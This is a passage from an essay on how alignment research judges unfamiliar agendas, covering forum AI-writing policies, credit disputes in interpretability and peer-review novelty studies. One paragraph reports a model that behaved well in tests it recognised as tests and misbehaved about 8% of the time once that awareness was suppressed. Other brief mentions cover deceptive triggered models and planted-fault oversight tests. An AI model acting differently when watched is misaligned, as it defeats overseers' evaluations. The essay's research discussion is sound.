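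2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, register its predictions publicly, and run an experiment that could show it to be false.
3. Write the shortest and simplest version possible, link to the data and the model's evaluation, and politely ask for feedback without praising the work.

The guides disagree about the first test. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* calls AI judgements of quality nearly worthless, because a model will praise anything reasonably coherent, or criticise everything if told to be brutal. The prompt that eggsyntax wrote is meant to avoid this problem, but the post gives no figures on how often the prompt rejects good work or passes bad work.

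The experimental test drew the strongest criticism. Charlie Steiner pointed out that scientists also make observations, build equipment and explain existing results, often without a hypothesis of their own to test. He would ask instead whether authors know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to others. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that any exception would let people who had fooled themselves avoid the test. Steiner's objection is serious for research agendas, because people who propose them often need support to develop a testable hypothesis. Even a very good theoretical agenda could therefore fail the test.

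Both guides describe the models of 2025. Even then, eggsyntax warned readers not to dismiss an idea just because an AI had helped with it. Models have since become much better at research, so their involvement is now weaker evidence against a proposal. It still doesn't show that the author understands the proposal's claims.

That last concern shapes LessWrong's present rules. Its earlier policy let people use AI as a writing assistant if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, vouched for everything and avoided the usual AI style. The moderators later admitted that this amounted to a ban, which they had enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. Their new policy, announced in 2026 in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put AI output in labelled blocks, including text that a person wrote and a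 model substantially revised. Light editing, research help and computer code are exempt. Software automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, now including those by established users. A new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it is mostly labelled AI text.

The moderators want posts to be testimony, so that a reader who asks why the author is confident of something gets a real answer. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, complained that the rule didn't distinguish careful use of AI from careless use. He dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result. He thought the rule would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output, and he expected people to skip anything with that label. Moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged them. One added that authors who stand behind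 heavily edited text can ask for permission before publishing.

Under a policy updated on 3 July 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum, 2026) is trying out automatic labels based on a detector's score, rather than rejecting posts. It had asked authors to disclose AI use themselves, but some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort AI text and said they had substantially edited it.

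### Polanyi and Kuhn on orthodoxy

Journals had a version of this problem long before chatbots. In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued that scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Requiring plausibility and value makes scientists conform, while rewarding originality encourages them to dissent. Polanyi considered this tension essential, because scientific standards have to both impose discipline and encourage rebellion against it.

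Polanyi thought that cranks would swamp the journals without a test of plausibility. This would hurt every scientist, because scientists choose their problems in light of one another's results. He contrasted them with a group of women shelling peas, who would shell just as many if each worked alone. Scientists cut off from each other would soon run out of worthwhile problems.

As a young man, Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Most chemists rejected it for decades because it seemed to conflict with what physicists knew about the forces involved, but it later turned out to be largely right. Even so, he defended the system that had rejected it. Nathan Jones, in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, quotes him as writing that science needs an orthodoxy which "can permit only a limited degree of dissent", and that dissenters run grave risks. Polanyi asked only that scientists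 admit this openly. By that standard, keeping a public rejection log is better than saying nothing.

Thomas Kuhn made a related argument in a 1959 conference paper on the "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. He argued that innovators also need a firm commitment to a tradition, in reply to the many psychologists who associated creativity with independence and open-mindedness. J. P. Guilford, for example, thought that mass education discouraged creativity by stressing conformity, according to IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*. In Kuhn's view, a scientist who knows exactly what the accepted theory predicts can notice a result that doesn't fit, and will work on it long enough to learn whether the theory is at fault. On this account, a newcomer who hasn't absorbed the existing work is badly placed to overturn it.

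Both arguments assume that a field has accepted results to judge claims against. Wentworth and the Alignment Forum's administrators call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers don't yet share a theory or standard methods. A chemist who finds a claim implausible is usually relying on many measurements, while an alignment researcher may be relying on a few years of argument among colleagues. So Polanyi and Kuhn give good grounds for turning away a proposal that misdescribes how language models work, but much weaker grounds for turning away one that contradicts the field's current opinions, whose reliability is an empirical question.

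### Style and acquaintance as stand-ins for merit

The main objection is that readers can't detect merit in a two-minute look, so they go by style, vocabulary and whether they know the author. Some of the forums' own guidance supports this. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* says a first post has a better chance if it shows an understanding of the "rationality fundamentals" taught in the site's founding essays. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warns people who can't write well in English against having a model translate for them, because readers will recognise the style and stop reading, whereas broken English would probably do less harm.

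Being known already has mattered most on the Alignment Forum. An early answer to *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* listed being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work as one expected route. In 2021 an interpretability researcher complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* of being refused membership after a long and opaque process. The researcher had co-written a review of 70 papers, which was posted on the forum, but couldn't answer comments on it there. A moderator replied that the team basically never invites people it doesn't have a lot of trust in. He also conceded that the team might have a blind spot for this kind of work, because he hadn't followed its literature closely. Interpretability has since become one of the most popular areas of alignment research.

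Defenders of triage can reply that even an unfair cue is useful if it does better than picking proposals at random, because readers don't have time to read everything. Authors also control most of the cues. Anyone can write a short, plain opening, link to earlier discussion and avoid using a chatbot, and doing so shows some of the effort that fluent prose used to show. Acquaintance is harder to acquire, but it partly reflects a record of good work.

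This is a good defence of the individual reader, who may be right to stop after two minutes, but a weaker defence of the field. Suppose ten readers each miss 80% of good unfamiliar agendas. All ten will miss a given one about 11% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 80% of the time if they all rely on the same cues.

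## The case that the field rewards claims of novelty too much

Some researchers think unfamiliarity can help an alignment agenda as well as hinder it, because a new name and a fresh start attract students, money and attention while older work on the same questions goes unread. Researchers then rediscover known results, and newcomers repeat mistakes others have already corrected.

The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. Few alignment agendas have been taken up as widely. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described "enormous hype" and said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

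### A term coined for image models

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, in a series of online articles about circuits, which are groups of connected parts in a network that together do a job, such as detecting curves in a picture. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the term was used afterwards. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community that studied language models, so they have a stake in this history, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Neel Nanda.

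In 2020, machine-learning researchers worked mostly on images. They usually interpreted a model with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to its decision. Many had begun to doubt these maps, and Olah has confirmed that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from them. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that his approach was new and important for image models. Kaufer and Geisler measure novelty against what a particular community already believes, and by that standard his claim of novelty was sound.

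The community then turned to language models, which Olah and several colleagues began studying in 2021 after moving to Anthropic. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside language models since at least 2016, relating a model's behaviour to its layers, its components and the geometry of its internal activity. They had run a popular workshop since 2018, and their work got its own track at the field's main conference in 2020. They saw the newcomers' goals and methods as a continuation of their own work.

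The newcomers did bring new results. In 2022 they described induction heads, pairs of components that let a model continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", the model predicts "B" because "B" followed an earlier "A". Earlier researchers had described single components with predictable behaviour, but not how two of them worked together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the newcomers' discoveries excited the older community too.

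### Two communities with one subject

Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared their findings would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the newcomers' community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence for a lack of interest.

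When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. NLP researchers had learned years earlier that probes can mislead. Many probes that weren't carefully designed seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's success might reveal nothing about what the model had learned. Anyone who took up probes without reading this literature would have to rediscover the problem. The reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began in 2021 or 2022, after most of this work was done.

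By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people used "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- for research that finds the causal steps by which a model turns its input into its output
- for any research that looks inside a model
- for research by people from the newer community
- for all interpretability research.

The third meaning describes the authors rather than the work. In a widely read guide, Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and distinguished the field partly by its culture and "research taste". Andreas wondered whether the difference was mainly one of social networks.

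Established researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to the money and people the label had attracted. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants, and a Cornell professor observed that incoming PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

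This is some of the best evidence that the field over-rewards new names, because these researchers changed the label more than the methods. But Saphra and Wiegreffe inferred the motive from the circumstances. They didn't compare grants or student applications before and after researchers adopted the term, and some may have adopted it so that the newer community would read their work.

Publication counts can't establish how much attention the label attracted. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched one academic database and found 960 works from 2024 on interpretable machine learning, but only 23 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". The database omits blogs and forums, where much of the newer work appeared. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also think the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue. The list of contributors to Sharkey,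 Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, supports this view because it includes both Nanda and some of the people whose earlier work the newcomers had overlooked.

### How activation patching lost its origin

The history of one technique shows how credit can move without anyone stealing it. Activation patching tests what a particular part of a model represents. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, gives an example in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a comic song about interpretability research:

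1. The model reads "2 * (3 + 5) =" and correctly answers 16. A researcher suspects that one internal representation stores the sum in brackets, which is 8.
2. The model reads "3 * (2 + 1) =" and correctly answers 9. Here the same representation should store 3.
3. The researcher runs the first problem again, but replaces that representation with its value from the second problem.
4. If the guess is right, the model now computes 2 * 3 and answers 6.

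One success is weak evidence, and success on every relevant pair of problems is much stronger. Potts also warns that modern models have so many internal states that a researcher who tries them all may find a match by chance.

As far as Potts knows, Jesse Vig and colleagues were the first to use the technique on neural networks, in 2020. Atticus Geiger, who works with Potts, invented it independently. By the time Geiger's team published later that year, they knew of Vig's paper and cited it at length. In 2022 a team led by Kevin Meng used the technique in the ROME paper, which is about editing facts in language models, and called it causal tracing. The name "activation patching" seems to come from a 2023 paper.

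According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda's guide credited the technique to the ROME paper. The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not ROME, which uses it. A student who relied on the guide would have missed both papers from 2020 and been less likely to find the theory that Geiger and Potts were building on, which sets out when a simple causal description faithfully summarizes a complicated network.

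Researchers sometimes fail to cite work they know. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a network by swapping its internal activity. When a reader pointed to Geiger's papers, one of the researchers replied that the team had known them well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite them. Geiger's group still lost the citation, and readers couldn't see how the methods differed.

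### Steering and representation engineering

A second dispute over credit concerned steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity as it generates text. In an example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), adding a vector for weddings makes a model continue "I went up to my friend and said" with text about weddings.

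Alex Turner and his colleagues first presented this work on the forums. They acknowledged that others had added vectors to language models, but claimed to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vector. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, complained that they hadn't properly compared their method with a recent one that adds differences between models' weights. He also misread the post's formatting and thought it cited two related papers, when it cited 14.

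Another researcher, who set out the disagreement more carefully, saw all these methods as variations on one idea, since changing a model's weights and changing its activity usually work in similar ways. Researchers had already explored that idea thoroughly in image models, so he thought the post would mislead readers who didn't know that literature by calling its method "a new way of interacting with LLMs". Turner's group had a narrow claim to a new method, but the critics were objecting to the impression of a new field. Turner thanked the critic and said the comment would improve the paper. In the published version, his group describes the paper as unifying past work, but still in order to "introduce" activation engineering.

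Later in 2023, Hendrycks co-authored a paper on a closely related approach, which it called representation engineering. The NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov welcomed the paper as important but complained that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Hendrycks had made nearly the same complaint about someone else's paper a few months earlier. Researchers probably reinvent ideas more because the literature is large and scattered than because one community is careless.

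In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assessed what the representation engineering paper had added. He found little sign that its method beat an ordinary linear probe for reading what a model represents. But he thought the paper had usefully combined reading and control in one method, and that its framing might be an improvement on existing work. If he is right, the paper was rewarded partly for its framing, and some of that reward was deserved.

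Both names are still used, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats them as referring to one approach. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* credits Turner's group as the first to extract such vectors for concepts and use them to steer a language model, and calls the paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues a "seminal follow-up".

### Casper's charge and the replies

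Stephen Casper of MIT made the general charge in 2023, in a series of forum posts. He argued that the safety community's interpretability researchers worked in a few places, knew one another personally and often advised juniors to start projects instead of reading. He had co-written a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of networks. Of its 21 subsections, one was about circuits, and in only four did the safety community account for a significant part of the work. He listed several ideas that he thought the community had reinvented, reframed or renamed:

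- Safety researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. They explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Casper wrote that other researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012 as entanglement, and that a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used "polysemous" and "superposition".
- To explain a circuit, a researcher has to work out a program that does what the circuit does. Casper compared this with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which has textbooks on why the task is so hard.
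- He considered detecting a deceptive model, which behaves well until some trigger appears, to be almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training.

Casper was careful in assigning blame. He believed Olah's group had known about the work on entanglement, and he praised a later paper from the group for discussing it much more fully. But he complained that the new vocabulary had separated two groups who could have helped each other.

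Several readers thanked Casper for the references, but others thought he had overstated his examples. One said that a resemblance to program synthesis didn't make mechanistic interpretability a reinvention of it. Another called it a big stretch to equate deception with trojans, because deception depends on a model's reasoning and may not produce obviously different behaviour. A third doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's with similar experiments, and wanted Casper to show that someone had claimed a specific, already published result as new. This last objection is strong, because Casper's list mostly matches topics, not results. The history of activation patching meets the third reader's standard much better.

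Other replies defended reinvention. They argued that people don't see all the consequences of what they know, so an old idea in new words can lead them to conclusions they would otherwise miss. Working out a method alone may also teach someone how to invent methods, which reading about it wouldn't. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but didn't think this excused redundant work by people who weren't in contact. Two groups with different vocabularies can learn from each other only if some people read the work of both.

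### When the insiders changed their minds

Sparse autoencoders were the clearest sign that reputation, as well as evidence, was guiding attention. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero number stands for one concept. *Methodological disaster zone* traces the idea to course notes from 2011 and to a 2017 method for interpreting word vectors. Potts thinks these early contributions deserve much more credit than they have received.

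In May 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to make Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in all its answers. Potts recalls that for the next ten months people used "mech-interp" to mean only sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had not compared its demonstration with strong alternatives, such as telling the model to talk about the bridge. When Potts and his colleagues built a benchmark for steering, prompting did better than every internal method, and sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. He says that people gave little weight to most negative evaluations until influential insiders agreed with them, and that opinion then changed abruptly. Potts helped develop a rival method, so he isn't neutral, but Google DeepMind's researchers later reached similar conclusions about their own work.

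In March 2025 those researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. At the start of December, Nanda's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and turning to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team would measure progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to track the real goal. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely its autoencoders reproduced a model's activity, because nobody knew what a better score meant. It had learned more from tests such as whether classifiers built on autoencoders performed better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't.

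The main example of useful work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Nanda used the case to argue that simple steering can beat more complex methods. Steering was useful here whether or not the technique was new.

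The team was also unusually modest about novelty. It said its ideas weren't unique and linked to academics and safety researchers who had influenced it. When asked whether the new programme was really mechanistic interpretability, the team said no and called the question unimportant.

Hendrycks thought the community should ask how the older programme had gained its standing. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that attention should depend on a method's track record rather than mainly on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. In a comment on the DeepMind post, he blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah and called the outcome foreseeable. He was surprised that many readers disagreed. One replied that a few people do contribute far more than others, so giving them more attention can be reasonable.

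Hendrycks had criticised interpretability since 2021, so his objections weren't made in hindsight. But the article recommends representation engineering, which his own group named, and it counts saliency maps among the failures of mechanistic interpretability, even though Olah coined that term to set his work apart from saliency maps. When a label grows to cover a whole field, work under it can be blamed for other people's failures as well as credited with their successes. Potts noticed this too, and regretted that the DeepMind post had made people around him doubt interpretability as a whole. He also thought four years was far too short a trial for such an ambitious goal.

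Not everyone accepts proxy tasks as the remedy. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that lack their overhead, so the work that survives is what scores well rather than what produces understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Proxy tasks that expose an overrated agenda could also eliminate a good one that is slow to produce results.

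### The argument over a paradigm

This problem appears in a debate about whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic, as Wentworth and others say of alignment as a whole. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* argues that experiments inside models teach us little without better concepts to interpret them. It cites a thought experiment in which scientists apply such techniques to a microprocessor, a device that engineers fully understand, and fail to discover how it works. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey replied that the field has a paradigm, that this paradigm has produced two waves of research, and that the second wave had entered a crisis. A reader then asked why his history left out nearly everyone outside the safety community, when they had known about the relevant weaknesses for years.

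In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that young sciences are often qualitative. Biologists discovered cells long before they could usefully count them, so interpretability researchers may need to explore before they fix their measurements. Potts has some sympathy with this, but thinks new ideas find it harder to get noticed in a field without benchmarks. He thinks an outsider who does well on a shared test will probably get a hearing, but without one, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He would allow free exploration alongside frequent, cheap benchmarks, and says his group built its own in a few months on a very small budget.

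On this account, the field can over-reward some novel work and ignore other novel work for the same reason. If readers can't measure what a method achieves, they rely on its name and its backers, which favors a new term from Anthropic over one from an unknown researcher.

### Who gets the credit for a rediscovery

Mechanistic interpretability was taken up very widely under a new name, though many of its methods are old. This doesn't show that the name was the cause, because language models became famous in the same years, a rich company backed the work, safety funders wanted it, and some of its results were new. As with Shimi's historical examples, we also know about this case because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the new names that failed to catch on.

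Reinvention is common in every field, so it isn't evidence that this one is unhealthy either. Robert K. Merton, who attributed priority disputes to science's reward for originality, argued in 1961 that most discoveries are multiple, meaning that several people make them independently or would have if nobody had published first. He noted that many people had independently come up with this theory too. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases of multiple discovery.

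Giving all the credit to the first discoverer seems harsh if several people will usually find the same thing. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended this rule in 2003, arguing that society gains little from a second discovery of what it already knows. The rule is also central to his version of the argument that competition for credit distributes researchers well across approaches. Suppose two independent approaches to one result have a 50% and a 20% chance of success, and are equally likely to finish first if both succeed. If every success earned credit, the better approach would be 2.5 times as rewarding as the other. If only the first success counts, the chances of earning credit are 45% and 15%, so the better approach is three times as rewarding and attracts more people.

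The rule works only if readers can tell that the second discovery repeats the first. When the second appears under another name, in a community that doesn't read the older literature, the rediscoverer can collect the full reward. This can happen without dishonesty, but it gives authors less reason to search for earlier work. Strevens's argument also assumes that a second discovery is worth very little. That is doubtful in alignment, where replications are so rare that an independent rediscovery may be the only check a result gets.

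The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured the penalty for coming second. They used a public archive of protein structures to identify teams that had been racing, often unknowingly, to solve the same structure. The losing team's paper was only slightly less likely to be published, but it was about 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received about 20% fewer citations. Structural biologists they surveyed expected a larger penalty.

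These were close races between teams working independently, in a field where anyone can see that two teams have solved the same protein structure. The figures therefore don't show how much credit an alignment researcher would lose by admitting that a method was five years old. But they suggest that scientists lose less by coming second than they fear, even when everyone knows who was first. If the same is true in alignment, authors who look for their predecessors and name them give up less than they think.

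## Whether reviewers penalise novel proposals

People who think good unfamiliar agendas get lost expect reviewers to mark novel work down, while those who think the field over-rewards new names expect reviewers to favour it. Researchers have looked for both effects in medical grants, scientific journals and a machine-learning conference, which required a measure of novelty that doesn't rely on what authors claim.

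### Measuring novelty without asking the author

Most measures of novelty define a new idea as a new combination of existing ones. For the invented proposal to plant faults in the work of AI agents, an indexer might choose five keywords: AI agents, oversight, sabotage, software testing and error seeding. These form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If earlier papers contain every pair except those combining error seeding with AI agents, oversight and sabotage, then three of the ten pairs are new and the proposal's novelty is 30%.

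Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used keywords to measure how novel medical proposals were. A professional librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords from a fixed list of 26,579, and the team compared every pair of a proposal's keywords with the pairs in some 21 million medical articles.

Other researchers measure a paper's novelty by the pairs of journals in its reference list. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues rated a paper as more novel if it cited pairs of journals that other papers rarely cited together. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted only pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to journals that were further apart, as Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) explain in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* People who study patents do something similar with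 classification codes.

All these measures miss a new argument about a familiar subject, because it needs no new pairing. They can also give a high score to a pairing that is new only because nobody thought it was worth making. To exclude such cases, Ayoubi and colleagues count a new pair of journals only if at least twenty later articles cite the same pair within five years. But this makes success part of the definition of novelty, so reviewers can't know the score when they decide.

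Researchers who unknowingly reinvent a method can get a higher novelty score than if they had known about the earlier work. Suppose the fault-planting group had never heard of error seeding and called its method "sabotage sampling". A program that took keywords from the text would count four of the ten keyword pairs as new, since nobody had used that phrase before. A librarian who assigned keywords from a fixed list could prevent this, but alignment has no equivalent of medicine's list. Pairs of cited journals wouldn't work well either, because many alignment agendas mostly cite preprints and forum posts.

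Programs that compare whole texts do better in some respects. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested ten automated systems on AI papers. When they added a copy or paraphrase of a paper to the earlier literature, two of the systems almost always lowered the paper's novelty score, as they should. When they instead reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them across separate earlier papers, the same two systems lowered the score only 66% and 53% of the time. Real reinventions often repeat work that is similarly spread over several earlier papers in different words.

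### Medical ideas and Swiss grants

The fullest test comes from a US medical school's grants for research on endocrine (hormonal) disease. Boudreau and colleagues arranged for the school to ask for ideas first and full plans later. The school received 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each. The best 12 won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round with $1 million in seed grants.

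The team recruited 142 researchers from the university as evaluators. The evaluators had each published 101 papers on average, and about a third worked on the disease. Each scored the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and proposal authors didn't know each other's identities, and evaluators didn't see one another's scores.

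*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the study, estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about 7 places out of 150. Doubts about the feasibility of novel ideas could account for only a minority of this penalty.

The 2016 version found a curved relation between novelty and score. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth. A straight-line fit put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel one on a ten-point scale.

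That estimate is less solid than 2,130 pairings would suggest. The team could assign evaluators at random but not novelty, so it had to adjust for each author's record and for the proposal's topic, length and layout. It had the data to do this only for authors at the university, which left 689 pairings, or roughly 50 proposals with about 14 evaluators each. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily have been zero.

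Boudreau and colleagues were reassured that the penalty generally grew as they added controls, because hidden differences in quality would be more likely to make it shrink. They may be right, but the estimate depends on many adjustments to a small number of proposals, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on its size. They also acknowledged that very novel proposals might be of lower quality on average.

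The other main finding is much firmer, because proposals were randomly assigned to evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference between the closest and most distant pairings was 0.9 to 1.1 points, depending on the controls.

The team thought it more likely that specialists notice more problems than that they mark down their competitors. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own field, with no sudden drop for direct rivals, and specialists were no harsher on close proposals that were also novel.

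An alignment funder could easily give familiar proposals harsher reviewers by accident. For example, it might send an interpretability proposal to interpretability researchers, and a proposal from an unfamiliar discipline to whoever is free. An unfamiliar agenda that survives triage may therefore benefit from having no specialist reviewers, though the benefit is undeserved if specialists would have found real faults.

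Ayoubi and colleagues also found a penalty, but for scientists who had published novel work. They studied all 255 applications made between 2008 and 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative research whose reviewers know who the applicants are. They counted scientists as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that had never been cited together before, and others later reused the pairing. Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.7 points lower on a six-point scale and, after adjustments, were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded. The unadjusted gap was smaller, with roughly 29% of these applications funded against 47% of the rest, and only about 35 applications had a novel leader.

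A scientist who has published a novel paper may still propose something conventional, so this isn't direct evidence about novel proposals. But these scientists were not put off from applying in the study. They made up 17% of applicants but only 5% of the eligible scientists who didn't apply, and much of that difference disappeared once the team adjusted for seniority, funding and publications.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

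In many grant competitions, reviewers see one another's opinions before they settle on a final score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this in two medical competitions, one for computational approaches to health problems and one for research on microbes in the human body. The 369 evaluators made 761 assessments of 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal on an eight- or nine-point scale, most evaluators saw a range of made-up scores attributed to "other reviewers" and could then change their own.

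Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. But evaluators who had first given a high score mostly saw lower ones, and had more room to move down. Among evaluators with middling first scores, who could have seen either lower or higher scores, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up in the simplest comparison, and 0.66 down and 0.50 up after adjusting for the first score. So seeing lower scores moved evaluators more than seeing higher ones, but the difference is probably smaller than the gap between 0.76 and 0.45.

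In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. When they had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the merits of the proposal, and many pointed out additional weaknesses. When they had seen higher scores, 74% of their comments were about its merits, and more evaluators wrote only that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others.

The invented scores happened to match the real opinions of other reviewers in 160 cases. Among these, 40 scores went down and 14 went up, and four in ten of the proposals that would have won on their original scores lost their place.

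Lane and colleagues suspect that sharing scores favours safe projects, but they didn't measure how risky or novel the proposals were. Their argument works only if unusual proposals get more low scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) say in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, which can put them at a disadvantage when funders rank proposals by average score. For example, a proposal that two reviewers rate 9 and a third rates 3 averages 7, and ranks below one that all three rate 7.5. This is plausible, but Boudreau and colleagues looked for a wider spread of scores among novel proposals at the medical school and found none.

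LessWrong readers can usually see a post's score and comments before reading it. If the experiment's result also applies to them, early criticism will influence them somewhat more than early praise. But the evaluators in the experiment were anonymous, while forum readers often know who wrote a comment and how much to trust that person.

### Risk and novelty in US health grants

A proposal can be novel without being risky. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) uses "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project can succeed. Its example of novelty with little technical risk is Warren and Marshall's work on stomach ulcers, because the bacterial theory was easy to test. Marshall swallowed some of the bacteria to show that they caused inflammation. For over a decade, few scientists would build on Judah Folkman's research into how tumours grow blood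 vessels, because they considered it so uncertain. By the time they did, follow-up work may no longer have counted as novel.

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied the standard grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives to independent researchers. Their data covered 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, and the NIH renewed 45% of the grants for another period. They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

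| Measure of risk | What it captures | Drop in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the grant's work but not the earlier work it drew on | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Keyword pairs that the researcher hadn't used in the previous five years | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Keyword pairs that nobody else funded through the same review panel was using | 4.0 |

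Grants were more likely to be renewed if more of their keyword pairs had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. This advantage was about as large as the penalties for risk. The medical school and NIH studies therefore reached opposite results about novelty, although both counted new keyword pairs.

A penalty for risk can be sensible, since risky projects fail more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that this one is too large, partly because it was generally bigger for new investigators, whose prospects are harder to judge. Among the grants that the NIH did renew, patents also tended to cite work from the riskier ones more often, as we would expect if risky projects had to meet a higher standard.

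These are correlations, and the data include only researchers who had already won a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't distinguish people who failed to win a renewal from people who never applied for one. They also couldn't see the applications, so they inferred the risk of the next project from the papers produced under the previous grant.

The distinction is still useful for alignment. A neuroscientist who moves into the field with a method nobody else uses is pivoting and standing out, even if others have combined the same ideas before. A funder might reject this person because of the risk, while the applicant blames a prejudice against new ideas. Telling funders to welcome novelty wouldn't help much then, but a small grant for a first test might.

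### Forty-nine journals

The best evidence against a general novelty penalty comes from journals. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the review files of 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 sent to 47 journals in the physical sciences. The files include rejected manuscripts, which studies of published papers leave out.

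The team measured how unusual it was for each pair of journals in a manuscript's references to be cited together. It based the novelty score on the most unusual pairs and a separate conventionality score on the typical pair. A manuscript can therefore score high on both if it adds a few unusual pairs to many familiar ones.

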